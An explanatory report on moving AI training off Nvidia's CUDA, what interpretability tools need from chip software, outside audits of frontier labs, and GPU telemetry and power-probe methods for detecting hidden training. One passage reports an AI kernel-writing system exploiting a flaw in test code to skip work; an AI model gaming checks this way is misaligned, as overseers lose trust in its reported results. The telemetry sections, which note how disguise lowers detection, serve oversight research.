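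To move a model onto a different chip, the user changes one line of the Nvidia code, replacing "cuda" in `model.to("cuda")` with "tpu" for Google's TPUs or "neuron" for Amazon's Trainium. Code that already uses PyTorch's device-neutral interface doesn't need that change to run on Trainium, according to *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026).

The model can then run in two ways. In eager mode, PyTorch sends each operation to the chip as soon as the program reaches it. This is convenient for debugging but slow, because each operation needs its own compiled program and its own memory reads and writes. Both companies therefore offer a version that combines several waiting operations into one. Basile and colleagues report that this makes eager mode on TPUs 50% to more than 100% faster.

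To get full speed, the user calls `torch.compile`. PyTorch captures a whole graph of operations and derives a matching graph for the gradients. The chipmaker's software translates both into StableHLO, an intermediate language that several compilers share. XLA (for TPUs) or Amazon's Neuron Compiler then turns the StableHLO into a program for the chip. Compilation makes the first call slow, and a change in the shape of the data, such as a longer batch of text, can trigger it again.

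Multi-chip training also largely carries over. Both backends support PyTorch's standard methods for splitting a model or its data across accelerators. Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU* lists recipes for training particular models, including one for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 that Google validated on up to 8,192 chips.

### What "no rewrite" covers

Reuters' *Amazon Says Its AI Chips Will Work With Popular Coding Language* (2026) describes the move to Trainium as a single configuration change with no rewriting. That is fair for a model that uses only standard operations Amazon supports. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, ran on TorchTPU out of the box in Google's tests. Simpson also warns that a one-line change won't give peak performance.

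Amazon's test results show larger gaps. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) cites them from the release notes. In August, Amazon ran PyTorch's own test suite on Trainium and recorded about 154,000 outcomes, including 69,000 skipped tests. About 30,000 of the skips were routine. Amazon deliberately excluded the other 39,000 tests, most often because Trainium had no native version of the operation. These exclusions made up about 31% of the tests that weren't routinely skipped.

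That doesn't mean 31% of models fail, because one missing operation can account for many tests, and popular models draw on a fairly small set of operations. TorchTPU supports about 450, which is enough for the major model designs. The gaps matter more to a researcher trying something new than to a large company training a conventional transformer, which might never run into them. According to Frontier, TorchNeuron's beta excludes or restricts features such as sparse tensors (arrays that store only their non-zero entries), some forms of attention and data whose shape changes during a run.

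According to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*, an unsupported operation runs on the host computer's CPU in eager mode, with a warning, but causes compilation to fail by default in compiled mode. Using the CPU keeps the model working but slows it down. The matrix X from the earlier training example, with 8,192 tokens of 8,192 numbers each, occupies 134 megabytes at two bytes per number. A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second needs about 2.7 milliseconds to move it to the host and as long again to return a result of the same size. An H100 could finish the whole feed-forward multiplication in the time these transfers take.

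Unchanged code can also produce slightly different numbers. TorchNeuron runs 64-bit floating-point calculations at 32-bit precision, and combining operations can alter the rounding of intermediate results. Frontier advises customers to compare the outputs with those from a GPU before relying on them.

### What still needs custom kernels

A kernel written in CUDA won't run on a TPU or a Trainium chip. Labs write their own kernels where the standard ones are too slow, especially for attention, and someone has to rewrite these for each new chip. Google's language for this is Pallas, and Amazon's is the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI). A kernel used in training also needs a backward version to compute gradients, because PyTorch's automatic differentiation doesn't work inside custom kernels. Helion, a newer PyTorch language, is designed to let programmers write one kernel for several kinds of chip,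 and TorchTPU supports it.

Some models have dimensions that don't suit the chip they are moved to. Basile and colleagues often see models with attention heads 64 numbers wide, but current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at widths of 128 or 256. A lab designing a new model can easily choose a different width. Auditors and others who have to work with a finished model can't change the width without retraining, so they have to accept the lower speed.

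Early customers' experience shows that moving to Amazon's Trainium chips can still take considerable work. Frontier reports that Cartesia, a voice AI company, ran a standard pipeline on Trainium with few changes to its PyTorch code but was still writing NKI kernels for the layers that most affect speed. Deepgram, which transcribes speech, worked with Amazon for several months, and not every customer can expect that much help. In Amazon's announcement, Deepgram says it now processes about 60% more audio per dollar than on its previous GPUs, but that figure is for running a model, not training one.

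Teams still have to maintain their code after they leave Nvidia. Those that moved to Trainium early used Amazon's version of PyTorch/XLA, and AWS told them in its release notes that they would have to update their scripts for PyTorch 2.10 and later.

### AI that writes and ports kernels

AI is reducing the effort this work takes, but published measurements lag well behind the current models. *KernelBench* (Ouyang et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write faster GPU kernels for 250 PyTorch tasks. Even the best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases. Correctness improved a great deal when a model had a way to check its work. Nvidia engineers reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, working in a loop with a program that tested each attempt, wrote numerically correct kernels for all of KernelBench's simplest tasks and 96% of the next level.

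Translating code from Nvidia to AMD is easier because the two programming interfaces are so alike. In *CASS*, Heakl and colleagues (2025) trained models on 70,000 pairs of matching programs. The models translated CUDA source code into HIP with 95% accuracy, and the translated code matched the speed of native code in more than 85% of tests. Accuracy fell to 37.5% when the models translated compiled machine code. So a company with a program's source code can translate it much more accurately than one with only the finished program, even before considering what the licence allows.

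*MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven AI models on writing kernels for Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei's accelerators, and found that they did poorly on the platforms that were rarer in their training data. This adds to the network effects that already favour CUDA, because more people have written CUDA code for AI to learn from.

All these results are from 2025, and AI agents have become far better at long programming tasks since then, so today's models would probably succeed much more often. Google's TPU software now includes agents. One finds replacements for unsupported operations and compares the model's outputs layer by layer with a reference run on a CPU, and another writes and tunes Pallas kernels. These agents are mainly for running transformers, while a separate set of instructions helps engineers and coding agents port models for training.

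The comparison with a reference run is essential. In early 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that it said wrote much faster CUDA kernels, but outside users soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test code to skip some of the work. An auditor who relies on AI to port a tool needs a test that the AI can't exploit, and writing that test may take longer than the port.

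### Which labs train on several kinds of chip

Google has never depended on CUDA to train Gemini. Apple, which doesn't make its own training chip, used 8,192 TPUs to train the server model it described in 2024. Both companies' engineers worked in JAX, so they avoided the problems with PyTorch.

Anthropic uses the widest mix of chips. In October 2025, it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs and said its strategy combined TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. It called Amazon its primary training partner. Amazon's main Trainium cluster for Anthropic, Project Rainier, had more than a million chips in 2025, according to slides from AWS (2026). AMD may become a fourth supplier. *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (Liang, 2026) reported in July that the two companies were planning a large AI data centre that would not depend on CUDA.

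OpenAI has trained mostly on Nvidia's chips. In October 2025 it agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, but purchases alone are weak evidence that a lab can train on a chip, because the lab can use the new chips to serve its users and continue to train elsewhere. Running a finished model is easier to move to new chips than training one, since it needs no gradients and repeats the same operations.

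Anthropic's example is better evidence, though it may not generalise to labs with less support. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic and supply its chips, so they have a strong interest in making its code run well. A lab without such partners would have to do more of that work alone.

### Does CUDA bind everyone, or mainly smaller users?

Lattner thinks CUDA locks in the whole field because researchers and open-source programmers tune their work for Nvidia's newest chips first. A rival therefore has to match the work of the entire industry as well as Nvidia's own. It also has to support every combination of model, number format and batch size, and new research keeps adding more. Lattner sells a competing product and was writing in April 2025, before TorchTPU and TorchNeuron existed.

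ARPU argues that CUDA matters most to start-ups, ordinary companies and researchers, who can't afford teams of kernel engineers. About 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from five very large cloud companies that can afford them. ARPU says these companies keep buying from Nvidia because it can deliver complete working systems sooner than anyone else. By early 2026, Nvidia had committed roughly $100 billion to manufacturing and supply, which secures scarce memory and packaging capacity that rivals also need. If ARPU is right, perfectly portable software would do little to reduce Nvidia's sales to its largest customers in the near term.

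The evidence from the labs mostly favours ARPU's view. Google and Anthropic train leading models on other chips, so CUDA doesn't lock in every lab. Anthropic still buys Nvidia's GPUs too, as expected of a company that needs all the computing power it can get. Both lock-in and a chip shortage would raise Nvidia's revenue, so its growth doesn't settle the matter.

But ARPU overstates how far the largest buyers have escaped. It counts DeepSeek as an exception because the company wrote some of its code in PTX instead of ordinary CUDA. PTX is also Nvidia's, so that code is tied even more closely to Nvidia. The cloud companies also buy many of their GPUs to rent to customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describes a cycle in which start-ups build on Nvidia, so cloud companies have to stock its chips to serve them. A cloud company could move all its own training to other chips and still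 need to buy Nvidia's for smaller customers locked in to them.

Lattner also says that chipmakers' software teams tend to "chase the whale". When a very large customer makes specific demands, the engineers write special code to meet them and postpone work on a platform that would suit many smaller customers. This would explain why the biggest labs could leave CUDA first, even if its rivals intended to serve everyone.

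Huang attributes CUDA's value to the number of machines that run it. In an interview quoted by ARPU, he says that for a developer "the single most important thing you want is an install base", and Nvidia has several hundred million GPUs in use across every cloud. His point is a good one for kernels and specialised libraries, whose developers want as many users as possible, but it applies less to people who write only PyTorch, since their code can now run on rivals' machines too. According to Wheatley, Amazon has also contributed changes to PyTorch that separate several features from Nvidia's GPUs, which should help other chipmakers.

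Nvidia still treats CUDA's position as something to defend. In *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* (2 December 2026), Ahmed describes the company's next steps as keeping CUDA relevant and securing a future for open-weight AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The two goals would support each other if most people who download such models run them on Nvidia's chips, as seems likely.

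For smaller users, the difficulty now depends more on their code than on their size. A university group with a standard PyTorch model can probably try a TPU or Trainium within days, at least if it doesn't need top speed. The auditor in the earlier example paid for three engineer-months to port each tool. For a tool in plain PyTorch, most of that work may now be testing. A group that depends on custom kernels or unusual operations is still locked in unless AI can rewrite them and the group can check the result.

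Smaller users who leave Nvidia also lose some freedom to move between clouds, and often depend on a single cloud company instead of on CUDA. All the large cloud companies rent out Nvidia's GPUs, as do many neoclouds, whose main business is renting out accelerators. But Trainium is available only from Amazon, and most TPU customers rent from Google.

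## Does the chip's software limit who can build interpretability tools?

The chip's software is a fairly small obstacle to building interpretability tools for a finished model whose weights anyone can download. Most open interpretability tools are ordinary PyTorch code, the kind that became easier to move to Google's and Amazon's chips in October 2026. Researchers outside the leading labs more often run short of computing power, and they don't have the weights of the most capable models. The software causes problems mainly when a researcher needs values that fast kernels discard, or when a project is so large that it needs custom kernels.

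### How tools get inside a model

A PyTorch model is a set of nested modules, such as an attention block or a feed-forward block. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to one of these modules. Each time the module runs, PyTorch passes its input or output to the hook, which can save a copy or return altered numbers for the rest of the model to use.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) edit the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They prompt it with "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one feed-forward block to 10. The model then produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". With standard PyTorch hooks, the edit takes six lines of code, none of which names a particular chip.

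Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team. He found plenty of open software for training and running models but very little for examining their internals, so he borrowed the main ideas from Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. The library now loads more than 9,000 open models and can use hooks to save or edit any internal activation. Nanda describes a gap between people inside a well-equipped lab and people outside it, and he closed much of that gap by writing ordinary Python.

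Activations are hard to understand even after a tool has copied them, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it by two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

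x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f(x) says how strongly each dictionary item is present, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ sets an item to zero unless it passes a threshold. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second counts the items in use, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have between about 16,000 and a million items, and most are trained to use between 10 and 150 at a time. A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, so researchers can use it to trace how one item leads to another.

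Both methods need many activations. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, for up to 500 million tokens. Each token gives 2,304 numbers, so storing the full set at two bytes per number would take about 2.3 terabytes. Google trained Gemma 2 on TPUs, but the study used TransformerLens and a CUDA build of PyTorch. This was possible because trained weights are files of numbers, and researchers can use them without the kind of chip that produced them.

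### What fast kernels throw away

Attention is the main exception to the rule that a hook can copy whatever a researcher wants. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head works out how much every token should draw on every other:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Q and K are matrices with one row per token, d is the length of a row, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies A by a third matrix, V, to get its output. Interpretability researchers often want A itself, since it shows which tokens the head takes information from.

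According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the attention weights for one layer have the shape batch × heads × sequence length × sequence length. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens, 32 heads and 16-bit numbers, that comes to

32 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 4,294,967,296 bytes = 4 GiB

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so saving all its attention weights for this one sequence would take 128 GiB, more than an H100 can hold. The activations that pass from one layer to the next take only 64 MiB per layer.

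Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention writes the full matrix to memory, while FlashAttention, a family of fused kernels, works through it in small blocks in the chip's fast on-chip memory. For each token, the kernel carries forward the highest score so far (m), a running total (ℓ) and a running output (o). When it reaches a new block with scores s_j and values v_j, it updates them:

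m′ = max(m, max s_j)

ℓ′ = e^(m−m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s_j−m′)

o′ = e^(m−m′) o + Σ e^(s_j−m′) v_j

After the last block, o/ℓ equals the output of ordinary attention, apart from rounding. The kernel overwrites the individual attention weights as it runs, so a hook on the attention layer can capture only the output.

A tool can recompute the weights from Q and K. For the layer above, where each row of Q and K has 128 numbers, the multiplication takes about 0.55 trillion operations, or roughly half a millisecond at an H100's rated peak. Writing the 4 GiB result to memory would take more than twice as long. One head's weights take up 128 MiB, and one token's weights in that head take up 16 KiB. So the missing matrix is a nuisance for someone studying a few heads, but a serious burden for anyone who wants every attention pattern on long texts.

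Users of Hugging Face's library can also switch to basic attention with one setting, or register their own attention function. If they register their own function without a matching mask function, the library skips the mask, which can let tokens attend to later tokens without any warning. The tool would then record plausible attention patterns from a model that no longer works like the original.

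More portable software wouldn't restore access to the attention matrix. AMD's and Google's chips also use fused attention, because they too have limited memory bandwidth.

Compilers can also interfere with hooks. `torch.compile` can merge several modules into one program, and a hook added afterwards may never run. A hook that is already there when compilation starts can slow the program by forcing it to write out a value it would otherwise have kept on the chip. Researchers can leave compilation off for a few hundred prompts, but the extra computing time becomes expensive over billions of tokens. Software for serving models to many users was even more restrictive in 2024, when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that vLLM, Hugging Face's TGI and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM didn't let users inspect or modify a model's internals.

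### Which chips the tools support

The introductory example for TransformerLens runs on a CPU. The documentation for its `HookedTransformer` class lists shortcuts for moving a model to the CPU or to a CUDA device. AMD's version of PyTorch also uses the name "cuda" for AMD GPUs, so the CUDA shortcut should work on them too. On a TPU or Trainium, a user would need PyTorch's general command for moving a model, which Google and Amazon now support.

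Someone who runs TransformerLens on a new chip would still have to check the results. *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an automatic test report from TransformerLens, shows that the library's tests ran 66% of the 827 statements in the file for its older main interface. Running the same tests on a new chip would therefore leave about a third of that file unchecked.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NNsight, which handles all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations and isn't limited to transformers. They compared it with three other libraries, including TransformerLens, on activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into another to see how the answer changes. All four took about a third of a second on Llama 3.1 8B. These tests ran on Nvidia H100s, and a separate test of remote access ran on another Nvidia GPU. The results confirm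 that the tools work on Nvidia's hardware, but the tests didn't cover other chips.

JAX suits this style of work less well than PyTorch. JAX programmers usually compile a whole function, which returns only the values its author listed, so someone has to change the model's code before a tool can read an activation. Penzai, an open-source JAX library from 2024, makes that easier by representing a model as a structure researchers can inspect and edit. Google DeepMind exposed Gemma 3's activations with Mishax, an internal tool it has since made public.

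The two groups of tools are still used together in practice. Google trained the first Gemma Scope dictionaries mostly on TPUs, but *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes TransformerLens code so that outsiders can load Gemma 2 2B in the form its transcoders expect. The second release comes with a training tutorial in both JAX and PyTorch. Google's researchers studied Gemma on TPUs and outsiders studied it on Nvidia's GPUs, and both could do so because they had the weights. This is a rough test of whether software lock-in matters separately from access to the weights. It probably understates the effect of lock-in, because Google has plenty of engineers to make its own chips work. A small group with only TPUs might have struggled.

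### What the large projects cost

Large dictionaries take far more computing than hooks do. The first Gemma Scope used over a fifth of the computing that trained GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. For the second Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Keeping that much data in cloud storage would cost around $2.2 million a month, at a typical list price of about $20 per terabyte per month.

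Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also includes dictionaries that span several layers, which are much harder to train because each item can affect every later layer. Doubling the number of layers quadruples the parameters and, with ordinary kernels, the arithmetic. McDougall and colleagues therefore split the parameters across many chips and used special kernels that skip the zeros. If only 100 of a dictionary's 262,144 items are in use, an ordinary matrix multiplication on the output side does about 2,600 times as much arithmetic as necessary. Even with these measures, the team trained dictionaries spanning all layers only for the two smallest models.

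Chip software could limit who builds interpretability tools. Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, wrote the original sparse kernels in Triton for GPUs, and Google's team used a variant of them. A university group using an unusual chip might have nobody who could write such a variant, so it would have to train smaller dictionaries or wait for someone else's kernels.

Outsiders can avoid most of the expense when a lab publishes its trained dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reuses published transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, and releases more under an open licence. But outsiders who rely on published dictionaries can study only the models and layers that somebody else chose to pay for.

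Large dictionaries may also become less important. Google DeepMind's team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, finds that a model's ordinary neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. The subtitle of the transcoder comparison similarly describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". If these findings hold for larger models, researchers could skip the dictionary and read the neurons directly with hooks, which would need much less computing and no special kernels.

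### Sharing one large model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers to see which models researchers study. They ranked models by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models were available for part of that time. They attribute the gap between the models studied and the models available partly to engineering and infrastructure. Loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, or at least thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, and the experiment then has to work with a model split across several machines.

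Some of the gap probably exists because researchers choose to work with small models. Nanda tells newcomers that they can solve many important problems with a small model in a free online notebook, and a researcher who wants to test a new method has good reason to start there. The survey doesn't show which researchers preferred small models and which had no alternative. It also ended in 2024, when researchers could still use MMLU to distinguish the best models.

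The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets many researchers share one copy of a large model. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, and the NNsight library records it as a graph of operations. The graph can read values from the model and write altered values back. NDIF runs the graph alongside the model and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. In tests, using a model remotely was faster than loading it on a research cluster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

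Researchers can share one copy of a model only if the software restricts what each of them can do to it. Garcon let Anthropic's researchers run arbitrary code inside a model, so each of them needed a separate copy. NDIF accepts only computation graphs, so one user's edits don't change the model for anyone else.

NDIF also changes who has to deal with lock-in. It relies on NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, and runs mainly on DeltaAI, a university supercomputer with Nvidia's chips. If its operators moved to another make of chip, they would have to port and test the service, but its users could probably keep their experiments unchanged. That would leave users much better off than the auditor in the earlier example, who had to port every tool alone. However, they depend on the operators to host the models they want to study, and on the models' owners to give permission.

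NDIF does not provide access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could offer similar access without revealing their weights, since the service doesn't have to send the weights to users. They encourage companies to do so, but outsiders can do little more while the weights are secret.

### Finished models and live training runs

Studying a frontier model during training is different from studying a finished one. The weights change at every step, so a dictionary of features trained in the first week may fit the model poorly by the fourth. Labs often save memory by discarding activations during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. The model is also spread over thousands of chips, so a hook may capture only a slice of each activation.

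Nobody could save every activation from a large training run. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, and each of the model's 80 layers outputs 8,192 numbers per token. Saving only the activations between layers would take 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 20 exabytes for the whole run, almost 180 times the data used for Gemma Scope 2. An overseer would have to save a sample, for instance by recording activations on the same few thousand test prompts every day.

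Checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a lab saves during training, remove much of the dependence on the lab's chips. An auditor can load a checkpoint on any suitable machine and study it with the same tools as a finished model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models in 2023 so that outsiders could study how language models develop. But a checkpoint doesn't include the gradients or the training text, and auditors depend on the lab to share it. Frontier labs rarely publish even their final weights, so chip software is seldom the first obstacle for an outsider who wants to study their training.

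### What outsiders can see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently got unusually good access to a frontier lab. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. They also studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

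METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

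Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report and other internal data with METR, and this access led to a conclusion less favourable to the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

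METR's evidence came from records and interviews that the company chose to provide, so METR didn't need a tool for any particular chip. The case shows how much an outside assessment can depend on a lab's permission. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because METR was measuring the pace of research rather than trying to capture activations from a training run.

Legal and political authority didn't immediately produce the missing evidence either. In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) declined on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argues that commercial secrecy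 is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't rule out showing it to Parliament in confidence, and asks for a confidential copy by 11 December.

If labs let outsiders watch training directly, chip software would matter more than it does now. At Anthropic, an outside team would need tools that work with the company's own kernels and on all three kinds of accelerator it uses, so the team would probably rely on Anthropic's tools.

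## What does chip telemetry reveal about a training run, and to whom?

Chip telemetry can show that a cluster is probably training a model, how long the run has lasted and roughly how much computing it has used, but not what the model is learning or what it is for. Labs and cloud operators can read most of this data, chipmakers get it when customers choose to send it, and regulators usually see only the lab's own estimate.

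### What the interfaces report

| Interface | What it reports | Who can read it by default |
|---|---|---|
| NVML (Nvidia) | Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use, PCIe traffic, share of time the GPU was busy | Anyone using the GPU |
| DCGM profiling (Nvidia) | Activity of the matrix units (tensor cores), memory and links | Administrators |
| CUPTI (Nvidia) | Detailed counters for individual kernels | Administrators |
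| AMD SMI and Omnistat (AMD) | Power, utilisation and memory; optionally link traffic, hardware counters, kernel names and job records | Basic readings: anyone using the GPU; system-wide hardware counters: administrators |
| TPU Monitoring Library (Google) | Matrix-unit use, busy time, memory use | The customer renting the TPU |

DCGM, Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager, measures traffic over PCIe, the link between the accelerator and its host computer, and over NVLink, where traffic rises when GPUs exchange gradients. Nvidia's *Profiling* explains that DCGM's figures are averages, by default over one second, and don't identify the kernel responsible. Engineers who want that detail use a profiler such as Nsight Compute. Because it relies on the same counters, they have to pause DCGM's profiling first, and DCGM's readings go blank for the whole machine until they restart it. An overseer who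 relies on DCGM would therefore find gaps that have innocent explanations.

Nvidia closed the detailed counters to ordinary users after *Rendered Insecure*, a 2018 paper, described GPU side channels, which are ways to infer what a program is doing from its effects on the chip. An administrator can reopen them, and Nvidia's R610 driver added a way to grant profiling rights to one user or group without giving them control of the machine. A lab could use this to give an auditor access to the counters and little else.

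AMD publishes the source code of AMD SMI, its counterpart to NVML. According to AMD's *Metrics Available*, Omnistat can also link readings to a job's user, ID number and servers. It can record each kernel's name and duration only if someone loads AMD's tracing library into the job's software environment. A cloud operator might need the lab's cooperation to do that.

According to Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library*, the library samples a TPU's matrix units for 10 microseconds every second, and users can't change the rate. A 30-day run would produce about 2.6 million samples per chip, enough for a good average, but the short phases within a training step would be much harder to pick out.

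Chipmakers decide which of these counters exist. Nvidia warns developers that a counter on one generation of GPU may not be available on another. Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (March 2026) announced access to data on the machine instructions a TPU executes in each clock cycle. Outside toolmakers had to wait for Google to release this data.

### Telling training from inference

Training produces a regular pattern in power draw that inference (running a finished model) lacks. In every training step, power draw drops while the chips exchange gradients or update weights, because their matrix units are less active. In inference, requests arrive at irregular times and the weights don't change.

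Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier from nine NVML readings, including power, memory use and PCIe traffic. It works in four stages:

1. Software reads the counters once a second.
2. It cuts the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds.
3. It summarises each window by features such as average power, variability and how regularly a pattern repeats.
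4. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, compares these features with labelled examples and estimates the probability of training.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they tested it on a GPU model left out of the examples it learned from, accuracy on undisguised workloads was at least 99.4%. But a classifier that learned from a single consumer card often fell below 50% accuracy on data-centre GPUs, so success on new hardware depended on varied examples. Deliberately disguising workloads also lowered detection, to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases.

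Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms when training is rare. The classifier recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. Suppose a cloud operator checks one window of telemetry from each of 1,000 GPUs, of which 20 are training. The classifier would flag about 20 GPUs correctly and 30 wrongly. Repeated checks would help, unless the same unusual workload is wrongly flagged every time.

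More detailed counters don't necessarily make a better monitor. Rahman and Tajdari compare their method with WAVE, a 2026 system that reads 24 counters for each kernel through Nsight Compute. On a different task from theirs, identifying families of inference workloads, WAVE was 87–93% accurate. But it added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

### Measuring power from outside

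An overseer with access to a chip's power cables can monitor it without the chipmaker's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training.

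Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to check whether a GPU was doing only the work its operator had declared. The detector learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of hidden training. It found all 188 hidden training episodes in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

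Kimpson's method depends on a recording that covers the permitted work and nothing else. When the recording left out idle periods, the detector raised an alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, which a verifier would notice at once. A recording that secretly included training was worse, because the detector could then miss training without any sign of a fault. The experiment also used only one GPU and a 168-million-parameter model, far smaller than a frontier model.

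Metering a whole building's power would require much less access. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method looks for power use that rises and falls about once a second, so other machinery or software with a similar cycle can look like training. Nobody has yet tested it on power readings from a real data centre.

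None of these four studies tested an AMD GPU or a TPU. AMD GPUs provide readings similar to NVML's, so Rahman and Tajdari's method would probably work on them once someone collected new examples. An external probe doesn't need a driver, but its classifier might also need new examples for each kind of chip. Getting permission to attach the probe is the larger obstacle.

### Testing a GPU without trusting its readings

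An operator with full control of a machine can falsify its telemetry. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, therefore ask what an overseer could learn without trusting the GPU's counters. They consider four situations:

- Neither the host computer nor the GPU is trustworthy.
- The host has a protected area for running the overseer's code, but the GPU is untrusted.
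- Both run in the chipmaker's confidential-computing mode.
- The whole host is trustworthy, but the GPU isn't.

Monfared and colleagues concentrate on the first situation. The overseer sends the GPU a new task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer arrives late. The researchers propose four tasks, each of which stresses a different part of the chip.

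In proof of work, the GPU searches for an input x whose hash H(x), a number that is easy to compute but hard to predict, is below a target. If each guess succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p guesses on average. The search time varies a lot by chance, so the overseer needs many rounds.

The GPU multiplies two large matrices, A and B, on its tensor cores and returns the result, C. The overseer can check C without repeating the whole calculation by choosing a random vector r and testing whether A(Br) = Cr. A wrong answer passes each test at most half the time, so it passes all five tests in the experiment at most 1 time in 32.

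In a verifiable delay function, the GPU squares a number repeatedly. Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding processors doesn't speed up the calculation. Solution times are much more predictable than for proof of work.

In a memory residency check, the overseer fills part of the GPU's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable moments for a hash that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link.

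Monfared and colleagues ran the first and third tasks on a T4, a small Nvidia GPU from 2018, and the other two on an H100. Language models running at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of test data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory than in the GPU's. A 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out of the GPU, which visibly delayed the answers.

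Monfared and colleagues left the choice of alarm thresholds to later work, so they have no rates for false alarms or missed detections, and no accuracy figure comparable to Rahman and Tajdari's. The competing programs were mostly running already-trained models, so the tests can suggest that a GPU is busy, but not that it is training.

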